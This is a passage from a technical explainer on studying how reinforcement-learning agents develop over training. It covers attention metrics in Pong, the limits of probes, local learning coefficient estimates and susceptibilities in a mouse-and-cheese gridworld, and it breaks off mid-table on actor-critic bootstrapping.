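Researchers can also examine which parts of the input influence the agent's choice, without training a probe. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) does this for agents that play Pong, a table-tennis video game. Its attention-oriented metrics, or ATOMs, trace the network's output back through the layers to divide the credit among the pixels, then combine the credit for all the pixels of each object, such as a ball or a paddle.

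The team trained agents on ordinary Pong, a version with a second ball that earned nothing, and a version where both balls earned rewards. In all three, the agents' attention developed in the same phases. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study, reports that attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift came as the agent's results improved, but this is again only a correlation.

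Two further tests make the attention scores more convincing. When trained agents could reach only one of two balls, they usually went for the one that had received more attention. In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, agents trained with two learning algorithms gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while agents trained with two others gave about 20%. Changing the bricks' colour almost completely ruined the first group's play but hardly affected the second group's.

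Attention scores show which objects matter to the agent's choice. Probes also show what the network represents about those objects, which attention scores can't establish because a Pong agent could attend closely to the ball without representing where it will land.

### What a high score leaves open

A probe score doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. The network may contain a different concept that usually occurs with the labelled one, and testing on new positions won't reveal this if the two also occur together there. Intervening can help, but it is hard to change one chess concept alone. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so editing the position to change one concept also changes the other. Editing the activations avoids illegal positions, but a large edit can push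 the network into a state it never normally reaches.

A probe's score doesn't show how the network computes the concept. A probe could read the next push equally well from two Sokoban checkpoints, even if one extends routes square by square and the other recognises common arrangements of walls. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to examine the kernels or test both checkpoints on unfamiliar levels.

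A probe's score can also stay flat while the representation changes. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, probes recovered the hidden numbers perfectly from two trained networks and an untrained one. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in each network's activations the hidden numbers could explain. They explained 99% in the network trained with weight decay, 78% in the one trained without it, and only about 20% in the untrained network. When a probe's score reaches its ceiling early in training, this reverse measurement can show whether the concept continues to explain a growing share of the layer's variation.

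Finally, scores from different checkpoints may not be comparable if the labels become more or less common. Suppose a probe finds 90% of the squares from which the agent will push a box right, and wrongly flags 1% of all other squares. At an early checkpoint, where 2% of squares have that label, 65% of the probe's positive predictions are correct and its F1 is 0.75. At a later checkpoint, where 8% of squares have the label, 89% are correct and its F1 is 0.89. F1 rises even though the probe is no better at telling the squares apart.

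McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same labelled positions at every checkpoint. Bush and colleagues couldn't do this because their labels depend on how the agent behaves at each checkpoint. A researcher in that situation can resample the squares so that every checkpoint has the same mix of labels, or plot the share of pushes found and the false alarm rate separately. In the example above, both lines would stay flat, at 90% and 1%.

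## Detect stages of training without knowing the circuit

Probes and circuit measures can find only what a researcher already knows to look for. Researchers can instead measure how much the agent's performance suffers when its weights change slightly, which requires no knowledge of the circuit. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) did this for a small gridworld agent. Their measure rose sharply whenever the agent switched to a better strategy, and it kept changing late in training, when the agent's behaviour was nearly constant.

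### Wide and narrow valleys

The agent's regret can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the network's weights. Training moves the agent downhill into valleys. The weights can move some distance across a wide valley floor before the regret rises noticeably, but in a narrow valley a small change spoils the policy.

For example, suppose the network has a single weight w and the regret is w². The weights with regret below 0.01 lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and those with regret below 0.0001 lie between −0.01 and 0.01. Lowering the regret limit by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the range by a factor of 10. If the regret is w⁴, the same change shrinks the range only from about ±0.32 to ±0.1, because w⁴ is flatter than w² near zero.

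The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, is the exponent that describes this shrinking. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose regret is within ε of the lowest point, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which changes more slowly.) With two weights, x and y, the LLC depends on how each affects the regret:

| Regret | Shape of the valley | V(ε) is proportional to | LLC |
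|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Round bowl | ε | 1 |
| x² | Trough, with y having no effect | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | Trough with a flatter floor | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Each weight that affects the loss in the usual, quadratic way adds one half to the LLC, so the LLC is roughly half the number of weights that effectively matter. A large network can have a low LLC if most of its weights are redundant. Steepness alone doesn't change the LLC. The valley 100x² is narrower than x², but both shrink at the same rate and have an LLC of 1/2.

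*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2025) introduced the measure and a way to estimate it in large networks. The paper builds on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

### Why a worse policy can win at first

The theory describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. The initial distribution is called the prior. After n episodes, the density at a setting w is proportional to the prior density at w multiplied by exp(−nG(w)), where G(w) is the regret of w.

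The learner has to estimate G(w) from episodes that other policies may have played, so it reweights them. If the policy that played an episode had a 10% chance of choosing the actions in it and the policy with weights w has a 30% chance, the episode counts three times.

The belief that ends up in a valley depends on the valley's depth and volume. The depth contributes a factor of exp(−nG), where G is now the regret at the lowest point. Weights whose regret is more than about 1/n above that point receive little belief, so the volume that counts is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

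F = nG + λ log n

The valley with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The term nG penalizes regret and grows in proportion to the number of episodes, n, while λ log n penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior.

Now compare a simple policy with a complex one. The simple policy's regret is higher by δG, and the complex policy's LLC is higher by δλ. The difference in their free energies is

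F_simple − F_complex = n · δG − δλ · log n

While this is negative, the learner prefers the simple policy. The preference switches when the two costs are equal, at the number of episodes n* for which

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

As an invented example, let δλ be 30 and δG be 0.05. The ratio is 600, which gives an n* of about 5,100.

| Episodes | Cost of the simple policy's extra regret | Cost of the complex policy's extra complexity | Preferred policy |
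|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 207 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 250 | 255.5 | Simple, by about 250 to 1 |
| 5,250 | 262.5 | 257 | Complex, by about 250 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 297 | Complex |

The switch is sudden because belief depends exponentially on free energy. Belief shifts from strong confidence in one policy to equally strong confidence in the other over only 250 episodes. If the complex policy's advantage is half as large (δG = 0.025), the switch comes at about 11,200 episodes.

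Elliott and colleagues proved a version of this formula for reinforcement learning. They used it to predict that during ordinary training, regret would stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

### The mouse and the cheese

Their agent is a mouse on an 11×11 grid that has to reach a piece of cheese. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk into the outer wall. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by the number of moves.

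The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fixed share of episodes and can be on any square in the rest. Most of the results below come from runs with the cheese in the corner 40% of the time and a discount factor of 0.98.

The network has 15 convolutional layers, no memory and, counting from the layer sizes, about 200,000 weights. Its LLC would be about 100,000 if none of the weights were redundant. The team trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. They had no value estimate, so they used the discounted reward that followed each action instead of the advantage. Each of the 8,138 updates used 9,600 games played in parallel.

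The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could calculate the regret exactly at every checkpoint. Training usually went through three stages after the initial random policy:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
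| To the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The averages come from 25 runs with different seeds, of which 23 went through all three stages.

The up-or-left policy is very simple. It ignores the board but always leads towards the corner. However, the mouse keeps bumping into walls. On the top row, six squares from a cheese in the corner, it wastes half its moves. The policy's expected discounted reward from there is 0.80, compared with 0.90 for walking straight to the cheese. To stop bumping into walls, the network has to use the mouse's position. To reach the cheese wherever it is on the grid, the network has to compare the positions of the mouse and the cheese.

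The stages depend on the training conditions. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent learns to go there and ignores cheese placed elsewhere. If the cheese is placed at random in every episode, the agent has no reason to favour the corner, and the intermediate stages don't appear. In some settings between these extremes, the agent goes directly from moving up or left to seeking the cheese.

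The discount factor also affects the timing. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the start of the corner stage to within about 9%. When the cheese is in the corner half the time, the formula gives about 670 updates for a discount factor of 0.97, 920 for 0.98 and 1,670 for 0.99. This order is consistent with the free energy formula. When the discount factor is closer to 1, wasted moves reduce the return less, so δG is smaller and the switch comes later. But a smaller difference in reward also produces a weaker gradient, which would delay the change even if complexity played no part.

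### Identifying the stages

To identify the stages without using the LLC, the team compared each checkpoint's behaviour with the policies in the table. A policy is a list of four action probabilities for each of the 14,520 arrangements, or 58,080 numbers in total. For each stage, the team measured the distance from the agent's policy to the nearest policy that fits the stage's description. They counted the agent as in that stage if the distance was less than 15% of the largest possible distance.

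This threshold affects some dates more than others. For thresholds between 8% and 16%, the time from the corner stage to the cheese stage stays within 25% of its original value, while the time from the up-or-left stage to the corner stage grows by up to 43%. The method detects the corner stage too early with thresholds above 16% and finds no stages with thresholds below 5%.

Someone had to describe the possible strategies before a program could recognise them. Writing such descriptions is practical for a mouse on an empty grid, but not for most agents. The experiment therefore tests whether the LLC changes when training moves between stages that are already known.

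### Regret falls as complexity rises

In the runs with successive stages, the regret curve falls in steps and the LLC curve rises in steps at about the same points in training. Elliott and colleagues call these "opposing staircases".

Across the 23 runs, the average LLC and regret of the three stages did not lie on a straight line (p ≈ 0.0001). The team checked this to test the simplest version of the worry that the LLC is just the regret curve turned upside down and so adds nothing. The LLC isn't simply a measure of the size of the weights either, since their overall size rose steadily throughout training rather than in steps.

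A more interesting test used only levels with the cheese in the corner. On these levels, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour, with zero regret, so someone watching the agent couldn't tell when it learned to seek the cheese. The LLC measured on these levels still often spiked or changed slope at that moment. These estimates were much noisier than the original ones, so they are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the LLC can detect a change in the network from situations where the agent's behaviour stays the same.

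The LLC also fell gradually in the second half of the cheese stage in every run, while the policy and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding a simpler way to compute the same policy. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same environment, reports that several measures of complexity fell together during this period and examines which layers respond at each stage.

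*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) reports a similar decline in small networks that learn modular addition. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalise. It kept falling after accuracy on training examples and new ones had levelled off.

The late fall doesn't necessarily mean the circuit was reorganised. The network turns a score for each action into probabilities, and training may just have widened the gap between the best action's score and the rest. Suppose a disturbance to the weights reduces that gap by 2. With two possible actions, a gap of 2 would disappear and leave the agent choosing at random, while a gap of 6 would shrink to 4 and leave the right action with a probability of 98%. The second agent would have a lower LLC estimate even if both used the same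 circuit. Plotting the gap beside the LLC at each checkpoint would show whether this explanation is plausible.

### How to estimate the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume of a valley directly in a space with 200,000 dimensions. Researchers instead start from the checkpoint's weights, w\*, let them wander nearby and record how much the regret rises. Each step combines a small move towards lower regret, a pull back towards w\* and some random noise. The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. The estimate is

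λ̂ = nβ · (average regret while wandering − regret at w\*)

nβ controls how strongly the weights favour low regret over random movement. Elliott and colleagues set it to 1,000, so the estimate of 28.4 for the up-or-left stage means that wandering raised the regret by an average of 0.028. For the cheese stage, the estimate of 328.7 means an average increase of 0.329.

A rise of 0.329 is large in a game where the maximum reward is 1. The theory defines the LLC by what happens very close to the bottom of the valley, but these weights had moved far enough away to produce much worse agents. The regret can't rise by more than 1, so no estimate at this setting could exceed 1,000. The difference between the stages still shows that the same kind of disturbance does far more damage to the later policy, but it is less clear that 328.7 is close to the true LLC.

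Elliott and colleagues describe three ways in which the sampling can go wrong:

- **The weights find a better policy.** If the pull back to w\* is too weak, the sampling can train the agent further. The average regret may then be lower than at the start, which gives a negative estimate.
- **The weights wander too far.** The agent ends up about as bad as any generic policy, and the regret no longer reveals much about the valley it left.
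- **The weights barely move.** The regret changes so little that noise dominates the estimate.

Plotting the regret during sampling can reveal these problems. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows a case where the weights suddenly dropped into a different valley with lower loss. A smaller step size can prevent this, but sampling then needs more steps.

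LLC estimates also depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's step size and the strength of the pull back to its starting weights, and their estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that researchers should compare only estimates made with the same settings. Even then, a setting that works well for a simple early policy may let the sampler move too far from the weights of a more fragile later one.

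The method also takes a lot of compute. For each checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran five separate samplings of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step. This took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, while training the agent took about three in total. Applying the method to the 34 checkpoints suggested for Sokoban would take about 170 GPU-hours even for a network as small as the mouse's, so a coarse pass should come first here too.

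### From the ideal learner to real training

The theorem describes an ideal learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas real training has one setting and changes it step by step. The ideal learner can shift its probability to a distant valley in the loss as soon as that valley has the lower free energy, but gradient descent has to find a path there.

Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has established how the two are related, and they use the theorem only for qualitative predictions. A rough calculation supports this caution. Between the up-or-left stage and the corner stage, the average LLC estimate rises by about 98. If the regret falls by only 0.01, the theorem's formula puts the switch at about 114,000 episodes, or 12 updates, and a larger fall would make it earlier. The team's fitted formula for the timing gives nearly 1,000 updates. Errors in the LLC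 estimates may explain part of the gap, but the time gradient descent needs to find the better policy probably explains a large part too.

Other researchers have made some progress on the connection. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, cites work by Khan and Rue that derives gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies noisy gradient descent among weights that all have zero loss, and finds that the noise pulls the weights towards more degenerate regions, where more directions leave the loss unchanged. This might help explain why the mouse's LLC falls late in training, but the result doesn't cover networks whose activation functions have sharp corners, such as the ReLU in the mouse's network.

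The ReLU is a problem for the theorem of Elliott and colleagues too, since their proof also requires smooth functions of this kind. Several other assumptions limit what it covers:

- **No lucky episodes.** No episode can earn more than the best policy expects from the same starting state. This holds for the mouse, whose moves always have the same result. It fails in a game of chance where the best policy wins half the time, because a win earns 1 when the expected reward was 0.5.
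- **Well-behaved intermediate stages.** For a policy that isn't optimal, the theorem needs an extra condition on how much the regret estimates vary. The up-or-left and corner policies aren't optimal, so someone would have to check the condition for them.
- **A true valley.** The theorem compares local minima, places where every small change leaves the regret the same or makes it worse. But training left the early stages through small steps, so there may have been a gentle downhill route out of them.

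The plateaus could also have causes other than complexity. The mouse generates its own training data, and learning from self-generated data helped cause the plateaus in the two-situation example of Schaul and colleagues. Rising LLC estimates show that the later policies are more sensitive to changes in the weights, but not that the penalty for complexity delayed them.

Finally, this is one small network on an almost empty grid, where researchers can list every situation and describe the strategies in a sentence. In Sokoban or chess, many skills may develop at once, and their separate jumps could merge into one smooth curve.

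### Does the LLC measure what the theory says?

Dmitry Vaintrob has used LLC estimates to compare networks that memorised modular addition with networks that generalised. But in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain what these estimates measure in realistic networks. The theory is exact when the amount of data grows without limit and the network stays the same size. In the worst case, the data needed for its predictions to hold could grow exponentially with the number of weights.

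Vaintrob also objects that the theory needs the valley floor to be perfectly flat. Suppose the regret is w⁴ + 0.0001w². At tolerances well above 10⁻⁸, the first term dominates and the valley behaves as if its LLC were 1/4. At tolerances well below that, the second term dominates and reveals the true LLC of 1/2. Small imperfections like this are likely in a real network, so an estimate made at an ordinary tolerance may describe the valley's shape well but not match the LLC as the theory defines it.

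Vaintrob gives modular addition as an example. An analysis that treats the neurons as random samples from a common distribution accurately predicts the network's behaviour, and the volume of good solutions in that analysis doesn't come from a single degenerate point. He still thinks the measurements are valuable, and suggests describing them with terms from physics, such as heat capacity, that don't depend on the theory's limit.

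*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes a different objection, that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise to new data. A researcher could accept this and still use the LLC to find stages of training.

The best evidence for the estimates comes from networks whose true LLC is known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices and whose LLC has an exact formula. The samplers recovered useful information about the LLC in models with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight, and Elliott and colleagues used a sampler of this type. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that no one has proved that these methods converge in such loss landscapes, or explained theoretically why they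 work. Deep linear networks are also far simpler than an agent, and they don't generate their own data.

Cullen and colleagues provide some further support. They derived a formula for the LLC of their modular-addition networks, in which the LLC grows in proportion to the network's width. Their estimates also grew this way, although they warn against comparing the exact values with the theory.

Someone studying checkpoints mainly needs the changes to be real, and can test this without settling the dispute by repeating the estimates on a few checkpoints with different values of nβ and different strengths of the pull back to w\*. If the checkpoints stay in the same order, the curve is a reasonable guide to where to look for a new circuit, even if its values aren't true LLCs. If the order changes with the settings, a jump in the curve may come from the sampler.

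## Find which parts of the network take part in each stage

The LLC of a whole network can show when training changed something, but not where. In May 2026, Elliott and colleagues returned to the mouse-and-cheese task to find out which layers were involved. They divided the network into six components, estimated an LLC for each, and measured how each component responded when one starting position became slightly more common. They call this response a susceptibility.

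The components are three blocks of convolutional layers (9,728, 41,632 and 46,240 weights), two fully connected layers called FF 1 and FF 2 (33,024 and 65,792), and the policy head (1,028), which scores each of the four moves. To estimate the LLC of one component, the researchers vary its weights and freeze all the others.

### How a susceptibility works

Suppose we replace a small fraction h of training episodes with episodes that all start from one arrangement s of the mouse and cheese. This slightly changes the regret landscape, and with it how far the weights can move before the agent gets worse. The susceptibility of component C to s is the rate at which C's average rise in regret changes as h increases from zero, divided by the sampling constant nβ.

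Nobody has to repeat the sampling for each start, because this rate equals a covariance:

χ_C(s) = −Cov(r, eₛ)

Here r is how much disturbing the weights raises the average regret, and eₛ is the regret from start s minus the average regret, after the same disturbance. Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive value to mean that making s more common would increase the component's effective complexity, and a negative value to mean that doing so would reduce it.

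This isn't quite an ordinary covariance, because the estimate combines two sets of samples:

χ_C(s) = mean_C(r) · mean_all(eₛ) − mean_C(r · eₛ)

For mean_C, only the component's weights move. For mean_all, the whole network's weights move.

In an invented example with three equally common starts and two layers, disturbing the early layer always raises the average regret by 0.10, and disturbing the late layer always raises it by 0.05. These fixed increases simplify the formula to r multiplied by the difference between eₛ for the whole network and eₛ for the layer.

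| Start | eₛ, whole network moves | eₛ, early layer moves | eₛ, late layer moves | Susceptibility, early layer | Susceptibility, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.001 |
| C | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.008 | +0.004 |

For start C and the early layer, the calculation is 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.02) = +0.008. The agent's behaviour from C is fragile, so making C more common requires more precise weights, especially in the early layer. Making A more common has the opposite effect, because behaviour from A is robust. Each layer's values add up to zero because each one measures a start's difference from the average.

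The starts rank in the same order for both layers, mostly because both calculations use the whole-network column.

### The mouse's network at each stage

The researchers grouped the starts by where the mouse is relative to the cheese. An agent that only moves up and left can reach the cheese if it starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both. These are the easy starts, and the agent that heads for the corner also handles them well. Starts in the other five directions are hard.

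| Point in training | Components with the largest LLCs | Starts that stand out | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, up or left | FF 2 and policy head | Easy | 0.00035 |
| Stage 2, to the corner | Convolutional blocks | Easy | 0.0031 |
| Stage 3, to the cheese: start | Convolutional blocks | Hard, in a separate cluster | 0.0119 |
| Stage 3, to the cheese: end | Convolutional blocks | Clusters merging | 0.0022 |

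The spread is the standard deviation across starts and components, averaged over ten runs.

The shift between layers is expected, since the first policy ignores the board and hardly needs the convolutional blocks that process it. In stage 1 these blocks account for only 1.2% of the variation in susceptibilities. They become dominant when the policy has to depend on the agent's position. The LLC of every component peaks as the agent enters stage 3.

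The stage 1 network's susceptibilities separate the easy starts from the hard ones, but they would do so even if the network had no information about the board. Elliott and colleagues calculate regret from the actual positions of the mouse and cheese, so disturbing a blind policy changes its reward from starts where it can reach the cheese and has little effect where it can't. This explanation is simpler than the one they suggest, which is that the network already has some latent "understanding" of the environment.

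The clusters in stage 3 are more interesting because the agent by then does almost equally well from every start. Susceptibilities are large and positive for the hard starts but stay near or below zero for the easy ones. Elliott and colleagues propose that the network keeps a simple subroutine from stage 2 for the easy starts and adds a more complex one for the rest.

That can't be the whole explanation, because similar clusters appear when the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere and there is no corner stage for them to come from. At update 2,000, one or two of the four straight directions (right, left, up and down) stood out in 79.2% of 101 such runs. The directions that stood out varied between runs and depended mainly on the initial weights. When the researchers reused a set of initial weights and changed only the random choices during training, the same direction stood out every time.

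### Does the agent treat these starts differently?

To test the clusters without susceptibilities, the team steered the agent's activations. They recorded a layer's activations, moved the cheese to the mirror-image square on the other side of the mouse, and recorded the activations again. They then added increasing multiples of the difference to the original activations until the agent's preferred move no longer led towards the cheese.

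If the network uses a more specialised method for the directions that stand out, those directions should be harder to disrupt. In 79 of the runs with evenly distributed cheese, disrupting them at FF 2 took a multiple that was 0.076 higher on average (95% interval 0.054 to 0.098). The difference was positive in 76% of runs. It was similar at the third convolutional block and FF 1, absent at the second block and slightly reversed at the first.

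The researchers could also influence which direction stood out. Without intervention, "right" alone stood out in about 15% of runs. When they started an extra 20% of episodes with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, it stood out in 60 of 100 runs. With an extra 30%, it stood out in 77.

The results are less clear when the cheese is in the corner half the time. By the end of training, right and down were harder to steer than left and up by 0.25 in the 41 runs where susceptibilities singled them out, but still by 0.17 in the 63 runs where they didn't. Early in stage 3, knowing whether a direction was one of the easy two explained 25% of the variation in steering resistance. Adding susceptibilities measured with evenly distributed cheese raised this to 28%, so in this setting they add little to what someone could predict from the task.

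As a second check, Elliott and colleagues let the whole network's weights wander and averaged the regret separately for each straight direction. Early in stage 3, directions with low susceptibility also had low regret. The average correlation was 0.87 across 30 runs with the usual mix of cheese positions and 0.77 across 20 runs with evenly distributed cheese.

The team counts this as further evidence that the asymmetry is real. However, the susceptibility is already calculated partly from the regret from a start when the whole network moves, as in the second column of the invented table, so the two quantities would tend to correlate anyway. The team drew fresh samples for the check, so it does show that the measurement is repeatable, but steering is the more independent test.

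### Runs that skipped the corner stage

If the network inherits a subroutine from the corner stage, runs that skipped this stage shouldn't have it. With the cheese in the corner half the time and a discount factor of 0.99, 79 of 104 runs went through this stage, and the other 25 went straight from moving up or left to seeking the cheese.

At the end of training, starts below and to the right of the cheese stood out more in the runs that had visited the corner stage (p = 0.00016). They also stood out more in runs that had stayed in that stage longer. But those runs had entered the final stage later, so their clusters had less time to merge. When the researchers compared every run 6,000 updates after it entered the final stage, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.15). A weak correlation with the length of the corner stage remained.

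The steering results showed the opposite pattern. Early in the final stage, right and down were harder to steer than left and up, by 0.193 in runs that had skipped the corner stage and by 0.111 in runs that had visited it. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the simple version of their idea. The inherited subroutine may exist briefly and then disappear, or the clusters may be a temporary effect of having just changed policy.

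### Removing about twenty starts

The strongest result comes from changing the training distribution. In stage 1, a few hard starts have much larger susceptibilities than the others. In these starts, either the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse is on the left edge, or the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse is on the top edge. On the scatter plots, these starts form thin lines, which the researchers call streaks.

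The team trained 100 agents without these starts. As a control, they trained another 100 without the mirror-image starts around the bottom-right corner.

| Starts removed | Runs | In stage 3 by update 5,000 | In stage 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image starts | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Streak starts | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

Only about 20 of the 14,520 possible arrangements fit the description of the streaks, and they account for fewer than one episode in a thousand. Removing them had a surprisingly large effect, and the control makes it unlikely that just any small gap in the training data would do the same.

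These starts probably matter because an agent that moves up and left from them ends up in the corner, right beside the cheese. One stray step to the right or down then earns a reward, so these are among the few starts that can teach the early agent to leave the corner. The mirror-image starts don't offer this chance reward. A stricter control would remove other starts where the early agent sometimes reaches the cheese by chance but which have low susceptibilities. Without that control, the experiment shows that the high-susceptibility starts help cause the later transition, but not that susceptibilities identify them better than a simple count of lucky rewards would.

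Two-thirds of the runs still reached stage 3 without the streak starts, so the agent can also learn to seek the cheese in other ways.

### Changes under a nearly fixed policy

During stage 3 the policy hardly changes, but the susceptibilities shrink by a factor of 7.1 on average across the ten runs. The convolutional blocks dominate both the LLC and the susceptibilities throughout, so most of the decline occurs in those blocks.

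A susceptibility multiplies one amount of regret by another, so it shrinks quickly when the whole agent becomes more robust, even if the network isn't merging two subroutines into one. In 30 runs with the same settings, the median LLC at the end of stage 3 was 36% of its value at the start. If every disturbance caused 36% as much regret as before, susceptibilities would fall to 0.36², or 13%, of their earlier size, a nearly eightfold drop with no change in how the network divides its work. The widening gap between move scores, which might explain the falling LLC, could also explain the falling susceptibilities.

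Dividing the distance between the two clusters by the spread within them gives a better measure of merging, because uniform shrinkage wouldn't affect it. This ratio also tended to fall, but much less consistently than the raw distance. Its average rank correlation with training time was −0.52, compared with −0.96 for the raw distance. The average curvature of the regret landscape fell in only 19 of the 30 runs.

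The steering results give a reason to doubt that the asymmetry disappears. In the runs with evenly distributed cheese, the team's criterion picked out a direction in 80 of 101 runs early in stage 3 but in only 2 of 97 at the end. Yet the directions picked out early were still harder to steer at the end, by 0.127, so they apparently still differed from other directions in a way that susceptibilities no longer detected.

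### How close does this come to a circuit?

A susceptibility links a component to a situation. For example, it might show that the second convolutional block becomes more complex when the cheese is often above the mouse. It doesn't show what that block computes, which of its 41,632 weights perform the computation, or what the block passes to the next layer. To find the circuit, a researcher would still have to examine channels and intervene on them, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban.

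Small language models provide a better test, because researchers had already identified some of their circuits. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. They made a particular next token more common in a particular context, rather than making a starting position more common. They then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table of heads and tokens.

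The first pattern was almost the same for every head and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from the other eleven in all four models that the team trained from different seeds. For the mouse, one pattern also explains around 90% or more of the variation from stage 2 onwards, probably in part because the formula includes a shared whole-network term. Elliott and colleagues don't know what this pattern means in terms of starts. The language model result suggests that the small amount of remaining variation is a good place to look for circuits.

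Baker and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility to a token and the change in loss on that token after ablating the head. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that susceptibilities can't replace ablation for testing whether the model depends on a given part.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used the same measurements to guide training. Giving zero weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving those tokens two or four times their normal weight made the heads form sooner. Elliott and colleagues informally tried a similar method on the mouse. They calculated which starts should be more common to change the clusters, but got no clear result, possibly because nobody knows which circuit, if any, the clusters correspond to.

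### Local geometry and causal importance

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the local geometry of a model's components with their causal importance. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, and first used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets. For each of 144 components, they measured how steeply the model's predictions changed when the component's weights moved, and how much the predictions changed when they ablated the component.

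Changes in steepness and in the ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. A measure closer to the LLC, which counts the directions that the data constrain, was more specific to each component, but its correlation with the growing importance of the components in the bracket circuit was only 0.09.

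Ji and colleagues' results give reason for caution about inferring from a rise in a layer's LLC that a circuit is forming there, although they didn't measure susceptibilities. They also found that the usual sampler, at standard settings, moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. Elliott and colleagues didn't systematically test whether their clusters persist under different sampler settings, but they found that the clusters in runs with a bias towards the corner don't appear consistently when the sampling uses evenly distributed cheese instead of the training mix.

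### Using the method on a larger agent

Elliott and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for sampling, three times as many as they used to train all their agents. Measuring six components and the whole network, with five sampling runs each at about half an hour per run, takes roughly 17 GPU-hours per checkpoint. Language models take less compute to measure relative to their size because each sample needs only a prediction, while an agent usually has to play before its regret can be measured. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) already applies susceptibilities to reward models, which score a language model's answers, based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

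Nobody could test every starting position in Sokoban, but a researcher could compare boards with two equally good routes to similar boards with only one. A component doesn't have to be a whole layer, so the researcher could treat the winner-takes-all kernels as one component. If the kernels' susceptibility begins to differ between the two sets of boards at the checkpoint where cutting the kernels first affects the choice of route, the method would have found a known circuit in an agent. If the susceptibility begins to differ much earlier or never does, researchers would have reason to distrust the method on agents whose circuits nobody has identified.

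## Study the policy, the value estimate and leftovers of early training

The mouse trained without a value estimate, so it can't show how an agent's policy and value estimate affect each other. The Sokoban agents learn both at once. One part of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates value. Each learns from the other's output, so researchers can use checkpoints to study which one learns a concept first. They can also check whether this joint training leaves structures in the finished network that no longer do anything useful.

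### How a wrong estimate penalises a good move

Many algorithms don't wait for the end of an episode to judge an action. They estimate its advantage after a single step:

advantage ≈ reward + V(next state) − V(current state)

V is the critic's estimate, and this version leaves out discounting. Researchers call the method bootstrapping because an estimate stands in for the rewards the agent hasn't received yet.

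Suppose the agent in the key puzzle takes the key half the time and has just learned to choose the red lock 90% of the time. The critic's estimates are still the ones that were correct when the agent picked locks at random.

| | Correct values | Critic's old estimates |
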